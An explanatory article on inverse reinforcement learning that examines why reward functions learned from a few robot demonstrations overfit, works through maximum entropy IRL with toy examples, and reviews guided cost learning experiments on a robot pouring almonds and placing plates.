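# Why a reward function learned from a few demonstrations can overfit, and whether retraining it on each new task instance helps

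## What is a reward function learned from demonstrations, and what counts as a new task instance?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a reward function from demonstrations. Demonstrations are recorded examples of a task done well, and a reward function is a rule that scores how well any other attempt does it. A robot that has the reward function can practise without a teacher by trying something, getting a score and adjusting. Many engineers use a different notation for the same rule, with the sign reversed so that low means good. They call the rule a cost function and the methods inverse optimal control.

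People can give only a few demonstrations, which show little of how a task can vary. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) reports that learned rewards still often fail in new environments. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) had already proposed relearning the reward while the robot practises on the changed task, instead of reusing the old reward. On the hardest tasks tested, relearning typically succeeded more often than reuse, and the paper suggested that it did so by reducing overfitting. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what counts as a changed task and on how one tells an overfitted reward from a good one.

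### A robot pouring almonds

One of their tasks was to pour almonds from a cup in the robot's gripper into a second cup on a table. The *state* describes the situation at one moment. Here it was 40 numbers: seven joint angles, the positions of three points on the gripper, the positions of two points that software had picked out of the camera image, and the speed at which each of these was changing. The *action* is what the robot does next, here a torque on each of seven joint motors. The *dynamics* are the physics that turn a state and an action into the next state. The controller acted 20 times a second for five seconds, so one attempt is a sequence of 100 states and actions, called a *trajectory*. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action from the state.

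The reward function assigns a number to each step, and training searches for a policy whose trajectories have the highest total reward. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris, 2020) describes manipulation in general with the same elements, plus a discount factor that weights early reward more than late reward.

A good reward for pouring is awkward to write by hand. The cup has to stay upright until it is over the target and then tip, but a reward based only on closeness to the target would give a high score to a robot that gets there quickly and spills everything on the way. For a companion task, putting a plate into a dish rack, Finn and colleagues tried a hand-written cost, but the resulting motion was fast and rough, and it cracked a plate. For pouring, they collected thirty demonstrations by having people steer the arm through the motion, with the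 target cup at a different spot each time within a 28 by 13 centimetre rectangle.

### Why infer a reward instead of copying the actions?

Those thirty demonstrations already contain good actions, and the simplest way to use them is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. Its known weakness is drift, in which a small error puts the arm in a state slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, and the next prediction is likely to be worse there.

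A reward can also apply in situations the expert never demonstrated. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) gives the example of a car that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy can reproduce the expert's right turn at a particular junction but is no help at a junction the expert never visited, where a reward that favours high speed limits and few stop signs still applies. Similarly, a reward for pouring almonds into a cup applies wherever the cup stands, while a sequence of torques that hits one position will miss another.

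This is also why a learned reward can be worth keeping after training a policy that works. According to *DrS* (2024), which presents a method for learning reusable rewards, one can train a new policy on the old reward when the dynamics change, and this is sometimes more efficient than adapting the old policy.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why one should learn a cost function if the aim is to imitate, since learning it can take a great deal of computation and still doesn't specify how to act. That objection seems fair for a robot that will only ever face the situation it trained in. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) accept the point, though they study rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of behaviours rather than from demonstrations. They argue that if a reward is useful only for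 the policy it was learned alongside, the method has learned a policy, and the reward was only an aid in training it.

### The maximum entropy model

To infer a reward one needs some assumption about how demonstrations come about. The obvious assumption, that the demonstrator always does the best possible thing, breaks on the first clumsy demonstration. It also leaves too many answers: a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, the demonstrated one included. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a probabilistic version that much later work builds on. In the notation of costs it reads

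p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

where τ is a trajectory, c(τ) is its cost added up over all its steps, and Z is the total of exp(−c) over every trajectory that the dynamics allow. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Good trajectories are the likeliest, and worse ones become exponentially rarer: a trajectory that costs one unit more than another is about 2.7 times less likely, and one that costs five units more is about 150 times less likely. The name comes from the fact that, among all distributions that match the demonstrations on average in certain chosen features, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it commits to as little else as possible. (The formula holds as it stands when the dynamics involve no chance. Otherwise one multiplies in the probabilities of the state changes, which do not depend on the cost and so hardly alter the analysis.)

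Fitting the model means choosing the cost function under which the demonstrations are most probable. Taking the negative logarithm of the formula gives the quantity to minimise, the loss:

loss = (mean cost of the demonstrations) + log Z

Suppose only three trajectories are possible: pouring into the cup, pouring onto the table, and never tipping at all. The one demonstration is a pour into the cup. With all three costs at zero, Z is 3 and the loss is log 3, or 1.10. Lowering every cost by five leaves the loss unchanged, because the first term falls by five and log Z rises by five. The loss falls only if the demonstrated trajectory's cost drops relative to the alternatives. For example, raising the cost of the two bad trajectories to 2 while keeping the good one at zero reduces Z to 1.27 and the loss to 0.24, and the model then gives the good pour a probability of 79%.

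### Why Z has to come from samples

Z is easy to compute when there are only three trajectories to sum over. Finn and colleagues note that the first applications of the model computed it exactly by dynamic programming, which is practical only in small worlds with a countable set of states. One pouring attempt involves seven torques at each of 100 time steps. If each torque could take just ten values, there would be 10^700 torque sequences to sum over. Even with unlimited computing power, predicting where each sequence leads would require a model of how the gripper, the cup and the almonds respond, and nobody has that model for a real robot.

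What the robot can do is make attempts. These are the background samples, and they stand in for the whole space of trajectories:

Z ≈ average over the samples of exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ)

Here q(τ) is the probability density of that attempt under the robot's policy. Dividing by it corrects for uneven sampling, so an attempt the policy makes ten times as often as another counts for a tenth as much.

Each step of fitting lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the background samples. The upward push on each sample is proportional to its share of the estimated Z, so the attempts with the lowest current cost are pushed up most. If the policy makes two attempts equally often, one with a cost of 0.5 and the other with a cost of 3, the lower-cost attempt receives about 92% of the upward push on the two. If that attempt was a spill that looked like a good pour, the next version of the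 cost function should be less likely to give it a low cost. If it was a good pour, fitting still pushes its cost up, because the loss doesn't account for whether a background sample succeeded.

The estimate of Z can be far off when the samples miss trajectories to which the current cost function gives a low cost. Guided cost learning, the 2016 method of Finn and colleagues, therefore draws its samples from a policy that is improving under the current cost. The robot makes some attempts, the method refits the cost function against them, and the policy improves a little. Joint training repeats this cycle on a single version of the task.

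### Adversarial imitation

A closely related method, by Ho and Ermon, replaces the probability model with a classifier that estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the robot rather than the demonstrator. The cost is the logarithm of that estimate, so the policy lowers its cost by behaving more like the demonstrator. Training alternates between the classifier and the policy, much as joint training alternates between the cost and the policy.

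Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that for one special classifier the two approaches are mathematically the same. Its output for a trajectory must have the form

D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ))

with p(τ) from the maximum entropy model and q(τ) from the robot's policy. Training this classifier to recognise demonstrations then fits the maximum entropy cost inside it.

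An ordinary classifier has no such cost function to extract after training, which matters if someone wants to reuse the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if training succeeds completely, robot and demonstrator become indistinguishable, and the classifier outputs 0.5 for every state and action. The robot may pour perfectly by then, but a new policy can't learn from a score that is the same everywhere.

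### Task instances

Kroemer and colleagues model a manipulation problem as a task family, which is a probability distribution over similar concrete tasks, such as opening each of many doors. A task instance is one of those concrete tasks, such as pouring into a cup at a particular position. An instance is new if nobody demonstrated it, so even pouring into a cup halfway between two demonstrated positions counts as new. Instances can also differ in ways that require very different things of a reward function.

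The smallest change is a new starting position for the arm. The goal stays in place, but the reward has to score states along an unfamiliar path to it. Moving the target is a bigger change, and whether the same reward can still apply depends on its inputs. A reward for tipping the cup above the target cup can still apply after the target moves, provided the inputs show where it is, but a reward for tipping it above a fixed point on the table cannot. In the dish-rack task, Finn and colleagues gave the cost function the gripper's position relative to the target slot, so the inputs already accounted for much of the change when the slot moved. In the pouring task, the target cup's position was available only through the camera features, so the cost function had to learn to use them.

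A third kind of change is a different object, such as a taller cup or one made of clear glass. Kroemer and colleagues treat this as harder than transferring a skill to another instance with similar objects, because shape, physical properties and appearance can all vary together. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) adds that the camera's viewpoint also varies in practice. Moving the camera doesn't change the task, but it can still cause errors in a reward computed from images.

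Finally, the dynamics can change, so that the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. Fu and colleagues moved the walls of a simulated maze, and in another test shrank and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The goal stayed the same, but the old way of reaching it no longer worked. In the pouring task, replacing the almonds with water would change the dynamics.

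### What it means for a reward to overfit

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it does well on the examples it was trained on and badly on new ones. A learned reward needs a slightly different definition, because there is usually no list of correct scores to check it against, and its scores don't have to be correct to train a good policy. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward learned in a simple grid world whose outputs differed substantially from the true rewards. Policies trained on it still earned almost the same true reward as policies trained on the true reward function.

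So a learned reward has to be tested by the behaviour of a policy trained on it. The reward has overfit if it separates the demonstrations from the background samples used to fit it, but the policy does the real task badly in situations that data didn't cover. Those situations can be in a new instance, or in a part of the same instance that neither the demonstrations nor the background samples reached but that an untrained policy may well enter.

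### Three measurements

Experiments in this field report success rates that look alike and answer different questions. They differ in which policy the experimenter scores:

1. **The jointly trained policy.** Reward and policy train in alternation on one instance, and the experimenter then scores that policy on the real task.
2. **A fresh policy in the same instance.** The experimenter freezes the reward, sets the old policy aside, trains a new one from scratch on the frozen reward in the same place, and scores that.
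3. **A fresh policy in a new instance.** The reward stays frozen as before, but the new policy trains and performs where the cup, the object or the dynamics have changed.

The relearning test trains a new policy on a frozen reward. McKinney and colleagues argue for it because a policy trained jointly with a reward can behave well even when that reward cannot train another policy. Fu and colleagues say that benchmarks without any transfer amount, in a sense, to "testing on the training set".

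Retraining on each new instance means training the reward and policy together on an instance that nobody demonstrated. The results are easy to misread because the robot succeeds on a new instance, but it does so using the policy trained alongside the reward. Nobody has yet used that reward to train another policy.

All three measurements need a standard of success that is independent of the learned reward. In simulation, the experimenter can write down a true reward and hide it from the learner. On the pouring robot, Finn and colleagues put 15 almonds in the cup and counted how many landed in the target. A relearning test can also fail because the training procedure was too weak to find a good policy under any reward. To check for this, Fu and colleagues also trained a policy directly on the true reward. If that policy succeeds and the one trained on the learned reward fails, the learned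 reward is the more likely cause.

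## Why can a learned reward fit the demonstrations and still miss what matters?

Thirty successful pours of almonds into a cup also have incidental features in common. The elbow may bend to about the same angle each time, and the tipping may start about three seconds in. A reward that depends on the elbow angle could then distinguish those pours from the robot's early spills about as well as a reward that depends on where the cup is.

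Finn and colleagues suspected a problem of this kind when rewards they had learned once worked poorly on new instances. Their hypothesis takes up only a few sentences of the paper, but one can lay it out as an argument in four steps:

1. Demonstrations vary in few respects. Thirty pours with the same two cups can vary the target's position but not its height.
2. When two features of the situation never vary independently in the data, a reward that uses one of them fits as well as a reward that uses the other.
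3. A flexible cost function can use either feature, or any mixture. Engineers used to limit the choice by picking the features by hand, whereas Finn and colleagues fed the robot's state directly into neural networks.
4. In a new instance the features come apart, and a policy trained on the reward pursues whichever mixture the fit happened to settle on.

The robot's own attempts weaken step 2 somewhat. If the robot holds its elbow at the demonstrated angle and still spills, fitting raises the cost of that attempt, and a cost function that relies on the elbow angle alone no longer fits. But some features stay linked throughout a task instance whatever the robot does, and its attempts can't help separate them.

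In an example from *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm carries a mug across a table, with a laptop and a person nearby, and the demonstrator steers the arm along a curve. From that one demonstration, the robot could conclude that it should stay near the person, avoid the laptop, do both, or just move in curves.

Policies copied directly from demonstrations have the same problem. In a bookshelf task in *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with a particular background colour. Rebalancing the data to weaken that link raised the success rate to 84%. Such links can persist in larger datasets. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) argues that when a large collection consists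 of separate, narrow datasets, the camera's viewpoint can reveal which dataset a scene came from, and therefore what the robot should do.

### A hand and a target

A constructed example makes the argument exact. A hand moves along a line and stops at position x. The target is at g, and the demonstrator always stops right on it, so x = g. The learner has to work out whether the target matters or a fixed spot on the table, at position 10, so its cost function has a term for each:

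c(x) = w_r (x − g)² + w_a (x − 10)², with w_r + w_a = 1

Here w_r is the weight on the distance relative to the target, and w_a is the weight on the distance from the absolute position. The correct weights are w_r = 1 and w_a = 0.

If every demonstration has g = 10, the two terms are equal, and the cost is (x − 10)² however we split the weight between them. A thousand such demonstrations can't distinguish the splits any better than one can. The robot's attempts don't help either, because any given stopping point has the same cost under every split.

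If the target moves to 14, setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives a best stopping point of 14w_r + 10w_a. The hand stops at 14 with the correct weights, at 12 with an equal split, and still at 10 with all the weight on the absolute term.

Demonstrations with the target somewhere else would have helped, and the maximum entropy model gives the amount. Let the target be at g = 10 + d. Completing the square turns the cost into

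c(x) = (x − x\*)² + w_r w_a d², where x\* = g − w_a d is the best stop.

Suppose the likelihood is computed separately for each instance, so that Z covers all the places the hand could stop while the target is at this g. Then

Z = ∫ exp(−c(x)) dx = √π · exp(−w_r w_a d²)

The demonstrated stop, x = g, has a cost of w_a d². Adding log Z gives the loss:

loss = w_a d² − w_r w_a d² + ½ log π = d² w_a² + ½ log π

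The last step uses 1 − w_r = w_a. The term ½ log π is the same for all weights, so a demonstration at distance d from the usual spot adds a penalty of d² w_a² for putting weight on the wrong term.

| Target position in the demonstration | Penalty for the wrong term | Penalty at an equal split | Demonstration's probability density under an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | same as under the correct cost |
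| 9 or 11 | w_a² | 0.25 | 1.3 times lower |
| 14 | 16w_a² | 4 | 55 times lower |

Demonstrations at 9 and 11 do vary the target, but each penalises the wrong term only one-sixteenth as much as a demonstration at 14. An instance without a demonstration adds no penalty.

### Ambiguity that more of the same demonstrations cannot remove

The case with every target at 10 is an example of partial identifiability, which means that some differences between rewards have no effect on the behaviour the learner observes. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) analyse the general case in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* using the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the reward changes in a given direction. In the hand example, the curvature with respect to w_a is 2d². The larger the curvature, the fewer demonstrations the learner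 needs to estimate the reward in that direction, and if the curvature is zero, no number of demonstrations is enough.

They also bound how far a policy trained on the learned reward can fall short in a new setting. A setting is the dynamics together with the distribution of starting states, so moving the target creates a new setting if the target's position is part of the state. The first part of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrated trajectories. The second part comes from directions of the reward that matter in the new setting but have zero curvature in all the demonstrated ones, and more demonstrations in the old settings don't reduce it. If the hand's demonstrations include only targets at 10, the problem comes entirely from this second part.

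The theorem assumes a finite number of states, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and a demonstrator who follows the maximum entropy model with a known amount of randomness. None of these assumptions is guaranteed to hold when a neural network is fitted to a real robot's data. But they mostly make learning the reward easier, so dropping them seems unlikely to remove the ambiguity.

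Even complete knowledge of the demonstrator's policy would leave some ambiguity about the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves this with a simple choice of reward. The reward for each action in each state is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator chooses it. Under the maximum entropy model, this reward reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly, but it is only a restatement of the policy and contains no information about what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

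Potential-based shaping can produce more rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well. It adds an arbitrary bonus for each state and subtracts the discounted bonus expected in the next state. Over a whole trajectory, these changes cancel on average, except for the starting state's bonus, which the robot cannot influence.

The same paper proves that one policy is better than another by the same amount under all these best-fitting rewards, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. So within the original setting, it doesn't matter which of them the robot has. When the dynamics change, the subtracted bonuses still reflect the old next states, so they no longer cancel. Similarly, if the demonstrator always steered the arm around a box, the log-probability reward gives a low score to moving straight ahead at that spot, even after someone has taken the box away.

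It is possible to check whether new data would narrow down the reward functions that could explain the demonstrations. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018) consider costs that are weighted sums of candidate features. They build a matrix from the observed part of a trajectory, and its rank indicates whether the weights can be recovered. More observations tend to raise the rank.

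Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work instead with the set of all rewards consistent with the demonstrations. They prove that adding a demonstrator shrinks this set if the new demonstrator is close enough to optimal and spends enough time in state-action pairs that no one has visited yet. Suppose the existing demonstrations cover 100 state-action pairs and the new demonstrator spends a fifth of the time outside them. The set is then certain to shrink if the new demonstrator falls short of the optimum by less than 0.002, with rewards scaled to sum to one over all pairs. This condition is only sufficient, so a demonstrator who fails it may still help.

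### Overfitting a small sample

Real demonstrators also make mistakes, and a learner with little data can fit the mistakes. If the person in the hand example stops at 9.5 when the target is at 9, and at 10.5 when it is at 11, both errors are half a unit and happen to point towards 10. The best-fitting weight on the wrong term is then 0.5, since an equal split reproduces both stops exactly. With the target at 14, the hand again stops at 12. The same half-unit error towards 10 in a demonstration at 14 would have done much less damage, because it would have given the wrong term a weight of only 0.125 and the hand would have stopped at 13.5.

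Here the hand stops at 12 for a different reason. If the errors are random, more demonstrations at 9 and 11 will average them out and drive the weight towards zero, which more demonstrations at 10 could not do. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows how quickly this happens for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so doubling the demonstrations roughly halves it. But the paper weights the error in each direction by the curvature there, so the guarantee does not limit how wrong the reward can be in a direction with no curvature.

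The hand's cost function has only one free number, whereas in their simulated tasks Finn and colleagues fitted networks with about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters to between 20 and 32 demonstrations. Each demonstration contains many time steps, but neighbouring steps are so alike that they provide far less information than the same number of separate examples. The researchers penalised abrupt changes in the slope of the cost along a trajectory, which they regarded as a common symptom of overfitting. They reported that this and a second penalty improved performance. They also tried to learn a cost directly from camera pixels, but gave up because the problem was too underdetermined.

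In the experiments of Hwang and colleagues, the learned rewards responded to things that had nothing to do with the task. The state in their mug-carrying task consisted of 19 numbers giving the gripper's position and orientation and the locations of the objects and the person. A simulated user's preferences depended on some of five properties of the motion, such as distance from the laptop or the tilt of the mug. A language model used the user's instruction to mark which of the 19 numbers were irrelevant, and training then penalised the reward for changing when those numbers changed.

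Without this penalty, the same kind of network needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do comparably well at picking the better of two unseen trajectories. The improvement with more data suggests that the small sample caused a good part of its trouble. On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, random noise in the irrelevant numbers changed the output of the unpenalised reward considerably more than that of the penalised one. In these tests, the reward was used to choose among recorded trajectories. This is easier than using it to train a new policy, because a new policy can find trajectories unlike any of the recorded ones.

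### A reward that is flat away from the demonstrations

A reward can have its maximum in the right place and still be nearly useless for training. Suppose the hand can move along a line from 0 to 20, and the cost is 0 within half a unit of the target and 5 everywhere else. This cost depends on the target and not on position 10, so it is still correct when the target moves to 14. But a robot whose first attempts all stop between 2 and 6 gets a cost of 5 every time, so it can't learn from the cost that 6 is closer to the target than 2.

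The maximum entropy loss does not prevent this. For demonstrations that stop exactly on the target, the flat cost has a loss of log(1 + 19e⁻⁵), or 0.12, while the correct quadratic cost has a higher loss of 0.57. A steeper quadratic would do as well as the flat cost, so the loss doesn't favour flatness. But it does little to correct the flat region, because all the stopping points outside the narrow well together make up only 11% of Z. Once the bad attempts are clearly worse than the demonstrations, the loss hardly depends on how they rank against each other.

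Finn and colleagues found that for complex skills their learned costs tended to explain the demonstrations only locally, and *BC-IRL* (2023) describes maximum entropy rewards that are high only near the demonstrated states. More demonstrations can help by covering more of the space. A smoother cost function or background samples from further away can also help, but in the hand example neither would have fixed the problem that the targets were always at 10.

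### Experiments that looked inside learned rewards

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell tried to find out which features a learned reward used. Their experiments are small and now old, but one of them shows the whole mechanism.

The agent moved around an 11 by 11 grid towards a goal block, which was equally likely to be in the top left or bottom right corner. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching and covering the block, and 0 otherwise. The researchers recorded a trained expert and fitted a network to predict the reward of each move from one image before the move and one after. They gave the network the correct rewards as training labels, which makes the task much easier than inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner is given only behaviour.

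They then computed how sensitive the output was to each pixel. The correct rule needs both images, the first to locate the goal and the second to check whether the agent has covered it. The network depended almost entirely on the second. The researchers guessed that it had learned a shortcut, outputting 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in the second image and 1 if none is. This shortcut is always correct in the training data, because there the goal disappears from view only when the agent stands on it.

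To test the guess, they created images that the game would never produce. When they deleted the goal block, the network output about 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they put a goal in each corner and the agent on one of them, it output about 0. With many goals on the grid, its output was negative.

This example illustrates the coverage argument, and noise played no part because the labels were perfect. Yet the same reward still trained a good policy after the researchers added a second goal. In that grid it was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best the agent could do. The shortcut would cause real harm only if a new instance let the agent make goals disappear without reaching them. The researchers describe a version with an object that removes every goal block when touched. This reward would train the agent to go straight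 to that object, but they didn't build that version.

Their results on Atari video games are harder to interpret. In Seaquest, the learned reward depended mostly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step later, too late to be useful, and the network attended to the ball instead. Removing the display made the learned reward in Seaquest much noisier, but it did not widen the gap between a policy trained on that reward and one trained on the true reward. The first policy earned 41% as much as the second with the display and 58% as much without it.

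Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found more serious failures. They learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of trajectories rather than from demonstrations, using 52,326 comparisons for each task. In one simulated task, where a robot feeds a person with a spoon, the learned reward ranked pairs of held-out trajectories correctly 97.6% of the time, so by the usual test it had not overfitted. But a policy trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward.

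In most of the training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the distance between them shrank along with the signed difference between their positions. The learned reward used the signed difference, which falls below zero once the spoon passes the mouth, so it gave higher scores for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. It also scored the policy trained on it above the policy that fed the person properly, so weak policy training doesn't explain the failure.

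In another task, where an arm had to reach a target, the robot learned to spin at high speed, and removing the irrelevant joint angles and velocities from the reward's input helped a great deal. Removing inputs did not work for feeding, because a feeding reward should depend on the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, and the error was in how the reward used that position. Correcting it would have required many more training trajectories in which the spoon went past the mouth.

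## What did the robot experiment behind the retraining idea find?

Demonstrations show only successes, so the robot has to supply the failures to compare them with. In guided cost learning, the robot makes its attempts on the same instance it has to master, and it learns both a cost function and a policy. Finn and colleagues could therefore compare two ways of getting a robot to pour into a cup at a position nobody had demonstrated. They could keep the policy trained alongside the cost or train a new policy on the finished cost.

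### One round of practice

Most early methods adjusted the cost a little, solved the whole control problem again under the new cost, and repeated. On a real arm, every one of those solutions would take many attempts. Finn and colleagues put the cost update inside the policy training instead, so that each batch of attempts serves both purposes. The robot starts with a policy fitted to the demonstrations, which roughly reproduces their average motion, and then repeats four steps:

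1. Run the current policy several times (five in the simulated tests) and record the attempts.
2. Add them to the background samples, which include the attempts from all earlier rounds.
3. Update the cost network, lowering the cost of the demonstrations relative to the background samples.
4. Improve the policy under the updated cost, using only the latest attempts and staying close to the previous policy.

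Step 3 minimises the maximum entropy loss, with Z estimated from the samples. These samples now come from a series of policies, so q(τ) becomes the average of the densities under each policy. Some earlier researchers had proposed leaving this correction out. When Finn and colleagues tried that on a simulated point mass with a known trajectory distribution, the learned motion had about the right average but far too much spread.

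The method also includes the demonstrations among the background samples, so fitting pushes their cost up as well as down. Without this, the loss can fall without limit. Suppose the demonstration is a good pour and the only two background samples are spills. The estimate of Z then depends on the spills alone, so lowering the pour's cost from 0 to −100 lowers the loss by 100, with nothing to offset it. If the pour is also a background sample, its exp(100) enters Z and cancels the gain. Finn and colleagues found that the loss often kept falling in this way when they fitted the cost on small batches. Their later paper on adversarial networks gives a more general reason for including the demonstrations, which is that they supply low-cost trajectories that the robot's own samples may miss.

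Even so, the estimate can be noisy. Costs add up over 100 time steps, so if one attempt's cost is just 0.05 lower per step than another's, its total is 5 lower and it counts about 150 times as much, given equal densities. A few attempts can then determine the whole update. Fu and colleagues later built an adversarial version of the method that also scored whole trajectories, and they attributed its very poor learning to this kind of noise.

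### The limit on how far the policy may change

At each of the 100 time steps, the policy in step 4 computes the seven torques as a linear function of the state and adds random variation. For pouring, that takes 7 × 40 multipliers and 7 constants per step, or 28,700 numbers in all. Because the policy is so simple, the robot can calculate an improvement instead of finding one by trial and error. It fits a linear approximation of the physics at each time step to the latest attempts. It then uses the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard technique from control theory, to compute the best policy for that approximation and a quadratic approximation of the cost.

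The linear physics holds only near the attempts that produced it, and a policy that strayed far from them could look excellent on paper and fail on the arm. Each update therefore has to keep the new distribution of trajectories within a distance ε of the old one. The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Levine, Wagener and Abbeel (2015), in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*, had worked out a rule for adjusting ε, and guided cost learning uses it:

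new ε = ½ · ε · predicted improvement / (predicted improvement − achieved improvement)

If the approximation predicted that the cost would fall by 10, the limit grows two and a half times when the cost falls by 8, stays the same when it falls by 5, and halves when it doesn't fall at all. Joint training changes the cost function between rounds, which would spoil the comparison, so Finn and colleagues measured the predicted and actual improvements with the cost function that had guided the update.

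Small steps also keep the policy from overfitting to a poor early estimate of the cost. If the first cost function assigns too low a cost to a kind of spill, the policy moves only slightly towards spilling before the next round of fitting raises the cost of those attempts.

The update also favours randomness, so the policy keeps producing varied attempts. When Finn and colleagues removed this preference in the point-mass test, the policy's trajectories had the right average but no variation. A cost function trained on such samples would get very little information about what else the robot could do.

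### The hypothesis

Finn and colleagues say that one can often reuse a learned cost on new instances. On the most challenging tasks they tested, however, relearning the cost during policy training on each new instance "typically succeeded more frequently" than learning it once and reusing it. They hypothesize that training on a new instance gives the algorithm additional information about how the task varies, "thus producing a better cost function and reducing overfitting". Since the demonstrations cover so little of that variation, samples from a new instance should better show "the particular factors that distinguish successful task executions from failures".

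The hypothesis is about the cost function, so if retraining helps the robot for some other reason, the hypothesis is wrong even though the observation stands. The idea is also a side remark in a paper about an algorithm. In their abstract, Finn and colleagues describe how the method copes with unknown physics and complicated cost functions, but they don't mention relearning the cost on new instances.

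An earlier experiment from the same laboratory makes the idea believable. Levine and colleagues trained a neural-network policy to put a wooden ring on a peg, using four peg positions. The arm's pose differed so much between positions that the network at first learned to recognise which of the four it was in and ignored the peg's exact location. The researchers then shifted the peg a little on each attempt, which reduced the overfitting, and the policy generalised to all the test positions. However, only the policy had overfitted. The cost was written by hand, based on the distance between points on the ring and their targets. In guided cost learning, the robot must also learn the cost. When it practises at a new cup position, each round of fitting compares demonstrations from other positions with attempts from the new one, and no one marks which of those attempts went well.

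### Placing a plate and pouring almonds

Both real-world tasks used one arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot. For the dish rack, people guided the arm to place a plate at nine positions along a 43-centimetre rack. The robot then practised at a tenth position between the demonstrated ones. An attempt succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken in the correct slot. The paper's main text reports 25 to 30 demonstrations for each task, but the appendix reports 20 for this one.

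The cost function for the dish received 18 numbers: the positions of three points on the gripper relative to the target slot, and the velocities of those points. Because it received no absolute positions, it could not tie its score to a fixed place on the table.

The cost function for pouring had no such protection. It received the gripper's position as well as the two points from the camera image, so it could have favoured tipping the cup above a fixed spot instead of above the target. It could not have relied directly on the bend of the elbow, because its input was 26 of the 40 numbers in the state and excluded the joint angles and their speeds.

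To extract the two points, Finn and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, on 3,000 images from the thirty demonstrations. The camera can also pick up differences unrelated to pouring, such as the person who guides the arm during a demonstration but is absent when the robot practises. Finn and colleagues note that images from demonstrations and from the robot's own attempts tend to differ dramatically, especially when a person guides the arm, and that this makes it harder to learn cost functions from whole images. Some of the difference might also affect the two points.

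They also tried pouring with a simpler cost function, which they call affine. It applies a quadratic formula directly to the inputs, without a neural network to combine them first.

Finn and colleagues compared their method with one from *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011), which also learns from samples without a model of the physics but draws all its samples from one fixed policy. The original version learned rewards that were weighted sums of given features, and in a simulated car race it came close to the true reward from ten demonstrations. Finn and colleagues extended it to neural networks so that both methods could use the same kind of cost function. It doesn't train a policy alongside the cost, so testing it requires training a new policy on the learned cost.

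### The results

The percentages below are the share of attempts that succeeded for the dish task, and the share of almonds that landed in the target cup for the pouring task. The attempts are those the robot made while learning the cost function, and the times assume five seconds per attempt.

| Task and cost function | Method | Jointly trained policy | New policy on the learned cost | Attempts | Robot time |
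|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | Guided cost learning | 100% | 100% | 90 | 7.5 min |
| Dish, neural network | Relative entropy | none | 0% | 100 | 8.3 min |
| Pouring, affine | Guided cost learning | 0% | not reported | 120 | 10 min |
| Pouring, affine | Relative entropy | none | 0% | 150 | 12.5 min |
| Pouring, neural network (two cup positions) | Guided cost learning | 84.7% | 34% | 75 and 130 | 6.3 and 10.8 min |
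| Pouring, neural network (two cup positions) | Relative entropy | none | 10% | 150 and 150 | 12.5 min each |

The retraining idea is based on the result in the fifth row. Policies trained alongside the cost got 84.7% of the almonds into the cup, while new policies trained on the learned cost got only 34%. In the dish task, the robot succeeded every time with both kinds of policy.

With the affine cost, the jointly trained policy got no almonds into the cup, even though it also started from the average demonstration. The 84.7% result therefore depended on a cost function that could represent something about pouring, at least near the motions the robot was making at the time.

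The two methods' scores for new policies are more direct evidence about the costs. Guided cost learning scored 100% on the dish task and 34% on pouring, against 0% and 10% for the relative entropy method. Drawing samples from an improving policy seems to have produced costs that were better for training new policies. This supports the sampling method, but it doesn't show that adding a new instance helps. The relative entropy method apparently had 150 attempts for each of the two cup positions, more than guided cost learning had, and its cost was still poor.

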